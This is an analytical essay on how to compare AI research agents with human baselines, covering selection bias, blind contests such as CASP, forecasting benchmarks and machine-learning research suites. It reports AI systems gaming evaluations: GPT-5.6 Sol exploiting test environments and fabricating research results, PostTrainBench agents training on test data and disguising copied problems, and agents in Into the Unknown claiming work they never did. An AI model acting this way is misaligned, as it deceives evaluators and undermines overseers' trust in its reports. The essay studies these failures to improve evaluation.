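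Repeated feedback often causes less overfitting in practice than theory allows. Bertran and colleagues found no clear overfitting even when agents saw full scores across up to several hundred attempts, and they cite an earlier study of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little. They explain that successful strategies are usually simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent roughly matched the original result after reading a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), which is too short to contain much information about individual validation examples.

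When the agents could instead see the validation data and were told to maximise their score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. New agents working from short summaries reproduced none of these 38 inflated results and failed to reproduce six of the other 64. Evaluators could audit submissions this way, though they would have to pay for a second agent to redo the work.

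Large leads are therefore likely to survive ordinary feedback if the labels stay hidden, but small leads are less reliable. In the one-bit experiments, validation and held-out accuracy still differed by up to 1.9 points, which is enough to create or erase a one-point lead.

### The best of 150 attempts

Choosing the highest of many scores biases the result upward even if the agent learns nothing from the feedback. If each score has a standard error of one point, the best of 150 methods that only equal the human baseline will typically look about 2.6 points better than it, as in the earlier example. A single score will be more than 2.6 points too high about 0.47% of the time, so the chance that none of the 150 scores is that far off is 0.9953 to the power of 150, or about 50%.

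| Independent attempts | Expected lead of the best score, with no real gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points |
| 150 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Testing the winner on fresh data removes the bias, because the luck that got it selected doesn't affect the new score. Its expected lead falls from 2.6 points to zero. If evaluators require a lead of two standard errors over a known baseline, the best of 150 methods that are no better than the baseline will pass 97% of the time on the original data, but only about 2% on fresh data.

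A fresh test removes selection bias only if evaluators choose the winner before running it. If they retest ten equally good methods and report the highest new score, that score is again biased upward, by 1.5 points. Averaging the winner's old and new scores leaves half of the original bias, or 1.3 points.

Real methods differ in quality, so luck matters less. If true quality varied between the 150 methods with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about 5.8 points above the average, and about 1.2 of those points would come from luck. The bias is also smaller if the methods tend to fail on the same questions, because their errors rise and fall together.

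Chen and colleagues used benchmarks with only around 200 test examples on average. A score of 50% on 200 examples has a standard error of 3.5 points, although combining several benchmarks reduces the noise. They used a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, and they did not select methods based on its results.

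If a published score was the best of ten attempts and the agent's was the best of 150, both scores are inflated, but the agent's is inflated by about 1.1 points more. Confirming both scores on new data would be fairest. Some public contests, such as the NanoGPT speedrun for training a small language model, have their own rules for verifying records.

### Attempts that break the rules

Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts that break the rules. Suppose an agent tries a task ten times, solves it properly three times, fails twice and breaks the rules five times. Its success rate is 30% if the rule-breaking attempts count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 60% if evaluators discard them.

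METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half of the time. The model exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
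|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. Scored this way, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating attempts as successes would have made its time horizon more than 20 times as long.

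Each way of scoring violations depends on an assumption about how the model would have done had it followed the rules. Counting every violation as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding violations assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, which is doubtful if it breaks the rules mainly when a task is hard. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

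METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model and rule.

Research agents can fabricate results as well as break the rules of a test. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results" in its own documentation for GPT-5.6. Evaluators therefore need to rerun an agent's experiments instead of accepting the numbers in its write-up. They should also choose the rule for scoring invalid attempts before they see any scores, and publish the results under the other rules so that readers can see how much the choice affects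 the scores.

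## Blind prediction contests and forecasts of experimental results

In prediction contests, entrants submit by a deadline, before anyone has published the answers, so an agent can't look them up. The organisers score the entries once an experiment or event has supplied the answer. Human experts can enter on the same terms, which gives a human baseline on the same targets.

### CASP and AlphaFold

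CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has taken place every two years since 1994. Entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow, so there are always some structures that one laboratory has nearly finished and nobody else has seen.

For the 17th round, CASP (2026) asked laboratories for structures they expected to make public before September. The organisers released the sequences from late April to the end of July, and entrants submitted their models while the structures were still secret. Independent assessors then compared the models with the measured structures. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and entrants mustn't contact them. By long-standing practice, assessors see only group numbers until they have finished.

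Automatic servers and human groups in CASP work on the same targets but with different deadlines. In 2020, servers had three days to return a model without human help. Human groups had about three weeks and could look at the servers' models. A "human" entry therefore comes from a research group using its own software, other people's software and its own judgement.

The usual score for a single protein is the global distance test (GDT). A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

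GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If the percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the GDT is 77.5. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, since measurements have errors too. This gives the scale an upper reference point that doesn't depend on how good the other entrants are.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4. On the hardest targets, which have no similar known structure, its median was 87, compared with around 60 for the first AlphaFold, which won in 2018. Jumper and colleagues, who built AlphaFold 2, reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group.

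Few experts disputed the result. The other groups were trying to win the same contest, some with methods they had refined for decades, and the lead was far too big to be luck. One assessor's laboratory had failed for about ten years to work out a structure from its X-ray data, then solved it with AlphaFold's model. This is especially good evidence because no finished answer existed that could have leaked. Rivals had also taken the first AlphaFold seriously. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* quotes the researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi describing a "broad sense of existential angst" in the field after the 2018 contest.

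DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the human category, and its staff, who had spent years designing the program, intervened manually on some targets. They beat other research teams that also used programs, not unaided experts. The win is excellent evidence of the program's ability, but it doesn't show that AI can do the work of the people who wrote it.

By 2024, single proteins had become so easy to predict that they no longer separated the best groups. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants got the overall fold right for every target. A fixed benchmark would soon need replacing, but the organisers of a contest can choose harder targets. For 2026, CASP concentrated on areas where deep learning still does badly, such as antibodies bound to their antigens. It also included RNA and DNA, where the newer methods had usually done no better than the older ones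 in 2024.

The 2026 results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the candidate structures. People designed this pipeline too, and the report doesn't mention any entries by AI research agents.

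### Old targets and new models

General-purpose models have been tried on old CASP targets instead.

 

In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang cites a benchmark that recreated the conditions of early CASP contests. Frontier models beat the best automatic methods of that time on it. But the protein structures have been public for years, and Ouyang argues that the models are recalling them instead of working out how the proteins fold.

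Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and tested whether they could predict the next amino acid. The latest Claude models could, except when Tu shuffled the sequence. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relatives. These models have therefore learned general patterns in proteins as well as particular sequences. But predicting the next amino acid is a different task from predicting a protein's shape, and a good score on an old CASP target could come from recall, general patterns or both. New targets would at least rule out recall of the answer.

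The models still have clear weaknesses in predicting protein structures. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company's latest models match or beat specialised programs on most protein tasks, but not at predicting a complete structure. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can use databases of known proteins, and much worse when they can't. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. That would hurt them in CASP, where EnsembleFold won partly by choosing well among many candidates.

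### Epidemic forecasts

In epidemic forecasting, forecasts are due before the outcome occurs. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which started in 2020, collected weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of hospital admissions, from dozens of academic, government and company teams. Each team uploaded its forecasts to a timestamped public archive, so nobody could revise a bad forecast without detection.

Teams submitted a central estimate and several ranges of possible outcomes. The hub's main score rewards narrow ranges but penalises a team when the outcome falls outside them. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If one team forecasts 900 to 1,100 deaths, another forecasts 800 to 1,200, and 1,000 people die, the teams score 200 and 400. If 1,150 people die instead, the first team's score rises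 to 700 and the second team's stays at 400. The full score averages this calculation over several ranges and adds the error of the central estimate.

The teams forecast the same numbers by the same deadline, and the hub also combined their forecasts into an ensemble, usually by taking the median. Cramer and colleagues evaluated the first year and a half of forecasts of deaths and found that the ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual teams, whose accuracy varied widely. The ensemble is therefore a harder baseline for an AI system to beat than a typical expert team.

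It is much quicker to rerun a past season than to wait for a new one, and Google did this to compare its system for writing scientific software with the hub's ensemble. A rerun can use the same dates, places and scoring rule, but it gives the newcomer several possible advantages:

- Health agencies revise their counts for weeks afterwards. A fair rerun has to use the figures as they stood on each deadline, errors included.
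- Developers can try many models on the past season and report the ones that worked. The original teams had to commit to a forecast every week.
- A language model may have read about the season. One trained on text from 2023 has seen plenty about the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, and this can influence the forecasting program it writes even if the program itself sees only old data.

Evaluators can fix the data problem and reserve a later season for the final test, but developers will still know how a past epidemic went. A live test avoids this but takes months. It also produces less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Fifty states over 30 weeks give 1,500 forecasts, but results in neighbouring states and consecutive weeks tend to rise and fall together, so a lucky guess about one wave can improve hundreds of scores.

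### Predicting which experiment will work

Researchers constantly make smaller forecasts, such as which of two experiments is worth running. In BrainBench, Luo and colleagues tested this skill in neuroscience with 200 abstracts published in 2023. Experts changed the findings in each abstract but not the background or methods, and language models and neuroscientists had to pick the real version. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists, who were recruited through social media and an email newsletter.

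Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models to explain their choice, but checked which version of the abstract each model gave the higher probability. The real abstract might be more probable because the finding is plausible, or because the original wording is more coherent than the edited version. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider the task easy, since even a small fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7B, scores more than 80%. The findings were also already in print, so BrainBench is less securely blind than CASP.

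Wen, Si and colleagues removed the results from the text. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, for example two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked a model which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after June 2024, when the training data of their base model, GPT-4.1, ended. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for papers published before that date.

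The fine-tuned system was right on 77% of the test pairs, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right on about 52%. For the human comparison, the researchers chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited five people with relevant experience for each topic. About two thirds of these 25 experts had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction and received $50 for completing their set.

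| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no better than chance, which is striking for people working in their own field. But 45 pairs is a small sample, and random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. The system beat the combined score of the best expert on each topic by only two pairs, although that human score is inflated because the researchers picked the best experts after seeing the answers.

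The conditions weren't equal either. The system had studied 6,000 worked examples and could read papers at length, while the experts had nine minutes and no comparable training. But the scoring was stricter for the system, whose answer counted as wrong if it changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas.

A forecaster could also do well by always picking the newer idea, because authors usually publish new methods that beat the old ones. Wen, Si and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, but they concede that it may still rely on other superficial cues.

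Their most secure test used 33 comparisons from a study whose ideas had never appeared online. An AI agent generated about half the ideas, human experts came up with the rest, and researchers then carried them out. The system predicted 21 of the 33 outcomes correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing baseline, so always picking the baseline could also score well if most new ideas do worse. No experts made predictions on these pairs, so the test can't show that the system beats people on unpublished work.

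Later work has made such forecasters cheaper. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation (2026)* reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas. The correct answers come from public leaderboards, and the paper doesn't measure whether the forecasts help anyone choose better projects.

### Unpublished laboratory data

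Companies that run their own experiments can set questions without waiting for a contest. Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, has a test built on unpublished measurements of RNA sequences. A person or model taking the test gets a small set of sequences with a score for each, but isn't told what the score measures. They must predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible.

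Dyno has given the test to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology and refers to "human candidates," which suggests that Dyno used the test in hiring. If so, the candidates had good reason to try hard. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic limited its models to two hours of tool use and gave them a graphics processor.

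OpenAI and Anthropic have both compared models with these 57 people. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, reports the best of ten submissions, while Anthropic reports the average of eight.

| Model | Score used | Prediction | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Rosalind | Best of ten | Above the 95th percentile | About the 84th percentile |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mean of eight | Above the 90th percentile | Above the 75th percentile |
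| Claude Mythos 5 | Mean of eight | Above the 90th percentile | Above the 75th percentile |

Counting only the best of ten attempts gives GPT‑Rosalind an advantage. The best of ten randomly chosen human experts would rank at about the 91st percentile on average. GPT‑Rosalind's best design out of ten ranked at about the 84th, so the model may be weak at design by expert standards. Its prediction result is more impressive, but a single typical attempt could rank well below the 95th percentile. Anthropic's averages are the fairer comparison with people who each had one try.

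On average, Mythos Preview didn't beat the top person on either task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 two months later for its June *System Card* (2026), and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of the 57 people had. Eight more attempts drawn from the same human pool would have had about a 12% chance of including the best design. In a separate condition, models received reports and scores from eight earlier attempts and had 24 hours to improve on them. Anthropic says these results aren't comparable with the human ones, since no person had such help.

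Anyone who took the test in 2018 worked without today's AI coding assistants, so the same people might score higher now.

The human baseline on BioMysteryBench, a set of questions about biological data, depends on how evaluators count the experts' answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that up to five experts tried each question. 76 questions were solved by at least one expert, and the other 23 by none. Mythos Preview got 82.6% of the 76 right. A panel that gets credit whenever any member is right would, by definition, score 100% on the 76 and 0% on the 23. Comparing the model with a single expert is more informative, because it measures the model against one person's attempt.

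Anthropic's protein-design study has better laboratory evidence but a weaker human comparison. Claude models used specialist software to design small proteins that attach to a given target. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs worked, and that the laboratories testing them didn't know which model or campaign a design came from. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 40% of one model's designs for a target called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of those from human entrants in an earlier contest.

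That gap is large, but the humans had competed earlier and under different conditions. Nobody ran a human campaign with the same tools and budget as Claude, which had up to 2,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each target. Claude also had access to the results of four of the six past contests used for comparison.

A contest like AIntibody would be fairer. According to Aureka (2026), a biotechnology company that won one of the contest's three tasks, 29 organisations had 14 days to submit each set of antibody designs, one task allowed at most ten designs per team, and the organisers had all the designs tested under the same conditions. An AI research agent could enter under those rules, and a cap on submissions would stop it from winning simply by submitting many designs.

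Even a win there would cover only part of a researcher's job, because the organisers choose the question and supply the data. In the study behind the 33 unpublished comparisons, researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, while experts in the forecasting test took nine minutes per prediction. A good forecaster could save many of those hours by picking better ideas, but someone still has to come up with the ideas and run the experiments.

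## Benchmarks that take published results as the target

In a benchmark built from published work, the agent has to come up with a method, write the code and run the experiments itself. Evaluators compare its score with one people have already achieved. They don't have to wait for a new experiment for the answers, so they can build many tasks with little effort. However, the agent may already have read about the method that achieved the published score.

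Six suites of this kind appeared between October 2024 and June 2026. AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym use machine-learning papers, and *NatureBench* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, uses papers from ten journals in the Nature family. MLE-Bench uses Kaggle competitions. MLS-Bench gives the agent one component of a machine-learning system to improve, such as the optimiser, and the code of strong human-made versions. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

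| Suite | Tasks | Agent's limits per run | Human result | Best early agent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | 75 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours, one GPU | Medal thresholds | Medals in 17% |
| AIRS-Bench | 20, from 17 papers | 24 hours, one GPU | Best published score | Beat it on 4 tasks |
| ResearchGym | 5, from 5 papers | 12 to 24 hours, one GPU | Older methods, plus the paper's own | Beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs |
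| PostTrainBench | 28 pairings of a model and a test | 10 hours, one GPU | Companies' own tuned models: 51.1% | 23.2% |
| MLS-Bench | 140 components | 20 actions, 3 of them tests | Best human method that could be rerun: 42.6 | 36.0 |
| NatureBench | 90, from Nature-family papers | No web search | Score in the paper | Clearly beat it on 17.8% |

Newer models have since replaced every model behind these results. The human baseline also differs from row to row, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the suites by difficulty.

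### How papers become tasks

Lupidi and colleagues began with datasets whose best published score dated from 2020 to 2025. After checking each score, they had about 100 tasks from roughly 85 papers. Testing 14 agents at least ten times on each task used so much computing power that they cut the set to 20 tasks for the final benchmark.

They chose the 20 by sorting the tasks into four bands of difficulty and running a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters candidate selections and keeps those where each agent's average score is closer to its average on the full set. In the final version, the two averages differ by at most 0.02 on the normalised scale, and the mix of topics and the ranking of the agents are about the same as in the full set.

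The 20 tasks are therefore a good stand-in for the full set when estimating those 14 agents' average scores. But the algorithm wasn't designed to preserve the number of wins over published results, so four wins in 20 doesn't imply 20 wins in 100. The selection is also fitted to the agents of the time, and the 20 tasks might be easier or harder than the other 80 for a much stronger agent.

The other suites filtered even more strictly. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 prominent conference papers from 2025. A language model and some simple rules cut these to 90, and people picked the final five. NatureBench started with about 5,500 papers and kept 90, or fewer than 2%. It excluded studies that needed laboratory work, relied on human judgement for scoring, or used datasets larger than 50 gigabytes. The remaining research had already been reduced to a public dataset and a numerical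 score, so it suits agents well but is not typical of what these journals publish.

Converting a paper into a task can also introduce errors that make the paper's score impossible to reach, or far too easy. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked for such errors by putting the withheld method back into each task, and came close to the paper's results. *MLS-Bench* similarly rewrote every human method within the part of the code that agents may edit, and revised the task if the method didn't reproduce its published performance. A score checked this way is better evidence than one copied from a paper, because it shows that a person's method gets that score under the agent's conditions.

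Kaggle usually keeps the test answers private after a competition ends, so the OpenAI researchers who built MLE-Bench split the public training data into new training and test sets. They then looked up where the agent's score would have placed on the original leaderboard. The agent has less training data than the human entrants had and is scored on different test examples, so a score just above a medal threshold might have been just below it on the original test. The thresholds also depend on the number of teams. A bronze medal means the top 10% in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, but the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

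### What the agents beat

In AIRS-Bench, agents beat the state of the art on four tasks. Lupidi and colleagues describe the human and agent methods side by side, so readers can easily check whether each result is a research advance.

| Task | Published score and method | Agent's score and method |
|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two SICK sentences (accuracy) | 0.905, one fine-tuned model | 0.931, two fine-tuned models combined |
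| Similarity of two SICK sentences (correlation) | 0.854, one model with a new training objective | 0.89, weighted average of three models |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to in Winogrande (accuracy) | 0.85, a fine-tuned model from 2020 | 0.88, a newer fine-tuned model |
| Forecasting ride-share data (error, lower is better) | 1.185, a general forecaster not trained on this dataset | 1.153, a small network trained on it |

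The agents' programs worked and scored higher, but none of the four wins required a new idea. Combining several models and switching to a newer model are both standard ways to gain a few points. The forecasting comparison favored the agent, which could train on the data, whereas the human method was a general forecaster that had never trained on it. The published score in the first row comes from a paper about problems with the SICK dataset, and its authors had little reason to pursue the last few points of accuracy.

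The wins were also rare. Each of the 14 agents attempted every task at least ten times, and a task counted as a win if any of these 140 or more attempts beat the published score. Only 1.58% of agent-task combinations beat it. The average normalised score was 0.24, where 1 matches the published best.

In ResearchGym, an agent running GPT-5 had three attempts at each of five tasks. Its one success was in explaining a model's predictions from time series, where it beat both the older methods and the source paper's own method, which had earned a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its other two attempts at that task didn't beat even the older methods. With only 15 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. On average, the agent completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks, and it made little progress after nine hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5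 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar trouble doing well consistently.

On NatureBench, Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat the published result on 16 of the 90 tasks and matched it on 43. "Clearly" means a lead of more than 0.1 on the benchmark's relative scale, so the headline result depends a lot on the threshold the builders chose. Across 900 runs by ten agents, 45.5% of the valid successes involved turning the scientific problem into ordinary supervised prediction, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The builders call this translation rather than invention.

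Translating a problem into one that a standard predictor can handle can be valuable, because researchers would want to know if the predictor does better than their field's specialised method. When agents failed, they chose the wrong method in 45.1% of cases and ran short of computing power in 24.4%. Misunderstanding the task was a minor problem.

### A company's model as the human score

In PostTrainBench, each agent got one of four small base models and one of seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice, and had ten hours to raise the model's score on that test. Rank and colleagues took the human score from the companies' own tuned versions of the same models rather than from a single paper.

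The comparison is unfair to both the agent and the companies. The agent had ten hours on one GPU, while the companies' tuning takes thousands of GPU hours and teams of experts. But the agent could tune for a single test, whereas the companies wanted general-purpose models.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the companies' versions and 7.5% for the raw models. The rise from 7.5% is less impressive than it looks, because raw models often fail by not answering in the required format. Showing them a few worked examples, with no training, raises their average to 18.1%. An agent therefore has to score well above 18% before the result is much evidence of its skill at training.

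Agents did beat the companies in three narrow cases. Two were on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The agents' version of Google's Gemma scored 89%, against 67% for the official version, and their version of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 91%, against 84%. The third was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the agents' Gemma scored 33% and the official version 31%. Rank and colleagues call this gain substantial, but GPQA has only 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

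The 89% on BFCL also calls for some caution. GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved it, and that agent often trained on BFCL's test questions, which are in a file labelled "train". Rank and colleagues had a language model check every run for cheating and gave flagged runs the raw model's score. The 89% presumably passed this check, but they acknowledge that it can miss cases. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, was also caught most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied problems from a coding test and changed only the function names, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying.

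### Google's results on public leaderboards

In September 2025, Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system that writes scientific software. A language model rewrites a program, a computer scores the new version, and a search procedure decides which version to develop next. Researchers can also give the system ideas from papers. A person must supply the problem and the metric, so the system does a narrower job than a researcher.

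Google reported results in six areas:

- In single-cell biology, 40 of the system's methods beat the best human methods on a public leaderboard for combining data from different laboratories.
- In epidemiology, 14 of its models forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US forecast hub's ensemble.
- It also reported state-of-the-art programs for labelling satellite and aerial images, predicting brain activity in zebrafish, forecasting time series, and calculating difficult integrals.

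The biology result is the strongest, because other researchers chose the datasets and metrics. The task is to remove differences caused by laboratory equipment and procedures without removing real differences between cells. Google's best method scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard, by combining ComBat with another existing method, BBKNN.

However, ComBat is a 2007 method designed for an older kind of gene-expression data. Its place at the top suggests that nobody had tried very hard to win on this particular combination of metrics. The 40 methods are also less varied than the number implies, since many were improved or combined versions of published ones. The result still gives biologists a better tool, but it is weaker evidence that the system can outdo people who are competing with it.

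The COVID-19 comparison, discussed earlier, reran a past season, so Google's developers had advantages that the human teams didn't. None of the other comparisons was a live contest either. The human scores were fixed while the system searched for ways to beat them, although rivals can still submit new results to the leaderboards that accept them.

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, ScientistTwo, a newer Google system, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems (80%) from machine-learning conference papers. That is far above the 17.8% for Opus 4.7 on NatureBench. The difference could come partly from the papers and partly from the scoring, since one study may count any improvement as a win while the other requires a clear margin.

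Budget probably matters too. ScientistTwo cost an average of about $3,800 per problem in a sample of 33, at least 190 times the $10 to $20 that ResearchGym allows per run. Nine reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted human papers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the system's own builders, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no public release that would let others reproduce the results.

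### Current models against fixed targets

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly, as the rise from 17% to 64% on MLE-Bench shows. Gusev and Bernal Neira give another example, Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% of the tasks, and the later GPT-6 Astra completed 65%, a figure OpenAI reported itself. A current agent could therefore do far better on AIRS-Bench or ResearchGym than the early results suggest.

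The *Vals RSI Index* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, compares 27 models on four tasks from language-model development. Each agent had between 12 and 30 hours to work without help.

| Task | Starting point | Reference | Best agent by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.2435, a published compression program | 1.2505, Claude Fable 5.2 |
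| Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.3699 | 0.85, a human result from 2019 | 0.8232, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve an AI judge of web apps (agreement with people) | 50% | 93.6%, agreement between two people | 81.5%, GPT-6 Sol |
| Post-train a model for financial questions (accuracy) | 35.4% | 59.4%, a different AI model | 44.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Agents beat the reference on one task and nearly matched it on another. Three models passed the 2019 result with far less computing. Their programs trained for 30 minutes on one modern GPU, while the original trained for 175 hours on an older chip.

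But the agents could also draw on seven more years of research than the 2019 team. Vals AI reports that the best programs combined components such as RoPE and RMSNorm, which are now standard in language models but weren't used by that team. A present-day engineer with the same tools would probably beat 0.85 too. Vals AI doesn't present its references as a uniform measure of the best people can do, and only two of the four are published human results of the kind the other suites use.

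Post-training is difficult even with sixteen GPUs and 30 hours. Only seven of the 27 models improved on the starting point, and 18 made it worse. One of the seven, Claude Fable 5.1, trained two new versions, rejected both and submitted the original model with better instructions. This was a sensible decision, but a count of improved scores would not show it.

### Better agents or better memories

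A new model may do better on an old benchmark because it is more capable or because its training data included the answers. ResearchGym's papers from 2025 were probably too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, but the training data for a model released in late 2026 could easily include all five, along with their code and any later work that improved on them.

NatureBench's builders delete anything that reveals the source paper or its method, but this is only a partial safeguard because a model might still recognise the dataset. MLE-Bench's builders rewrote the competition descriptions to disguise them and found that GPT-4o did about as well as before. That is reassuring about a model from 2024, but it is little evidence about the newer systems that reached 64%.

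MLS-Bench guards against memorisation more neatly by giving the agent the code for the strongest human methods that its builders could reproduce. Remembering one of those methods therefore gains the agent nothing. Once someone publishes a better method, though, a new model could beat the baselines by recalling it.

The Vals language-model task gives fairly good evidence that agents have improved. Under the same limits and without internet access, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.9231 bits per byte and Opus 5.5 reached 0.8308. The reference paper is from 2019, early enough to be in both models' training data, so exposure to it can't explain the difference. Newer papers on efficient training might explain some of it, but knowing the recent literature is part of a researcher's skill, unlike memorising the answer to a test.

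Evaluators could separate gains in ability from leakage by testing an old and a new model on papers published between the two models' training cut-offs and on papers published after both. Suppose the old model beats the published score on 15% of each group, and the new model beats it on 40% of the earlier papers and 25% of the later ones. The 10-point gain on the later papers must come from ability, since neither model could have read them. The extra 15 points on the earlier papers could be leakage. The old model's equal scores suggest that neither group is easier, although measuring these differences well would take many papers.

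### Problems without a published score

Benchmark designers can avoid old answers by using questions that nobody has answered. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers. They collected 15, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists also listed conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet.

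Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, with internet access, no time limit and up to eight powerful GPUs. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty checks. The most common problems were that the paper didn't match its code or that its numbers contradicted the agent's own records. In 68 cases the agent claimed work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra was much better than the rest and passed the honesty checks on 11 of its 15 papers.

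None of the 135 papers passed, partly because the grading was strict. A paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 had missing or inadequate files, such as a plan written before the experiments or a log for each training run. Those requirements are reasonable, but many published human papers would fail them. When Lee and colleagues considered only the scientists' own criteria for success and accepted papers that met 90% of them, GPT-6 Astra passed on four of the 15.

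No human team attempted the same follow-ups under the same rules, so the benchmark can't measure the gap between agents and people. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader and may have favoured its own work. I'd put more weight on the false claims than on the zero, because a paper reporting an experiment that never happened is worthless even by a lenient standard.

This result also matters for the other suites. When a program computes the score on hidden data, an agent can't raise it by writing a misleading paper. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the agent's account of its work can be trusted.

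### What a count of wins leaves out

Across these suites, agents are good at improving a weak starting point but don't reliably beat a strong human method. All 27 models improved the starting program in the Vals language-model task. In MLS-Bench, the top agent averaged 36.0 against 42.6 for people, even though the agents could read the best human code before they began. However, at least one of the five agents beat the human average in four of the 12 research areas, including optimisation, where three did.

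A total such as "4 out of 20" doesn't show how much the runs differ. On BFCL, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 50.8 points, so its 89% with Gemma was far from typical. Vals AI ran each agent only once per task but tested each finished AI judge three times. One judge scored 73.2%, 74.6% and 70.7%, a range wide enough to reorder many of the models on that task.

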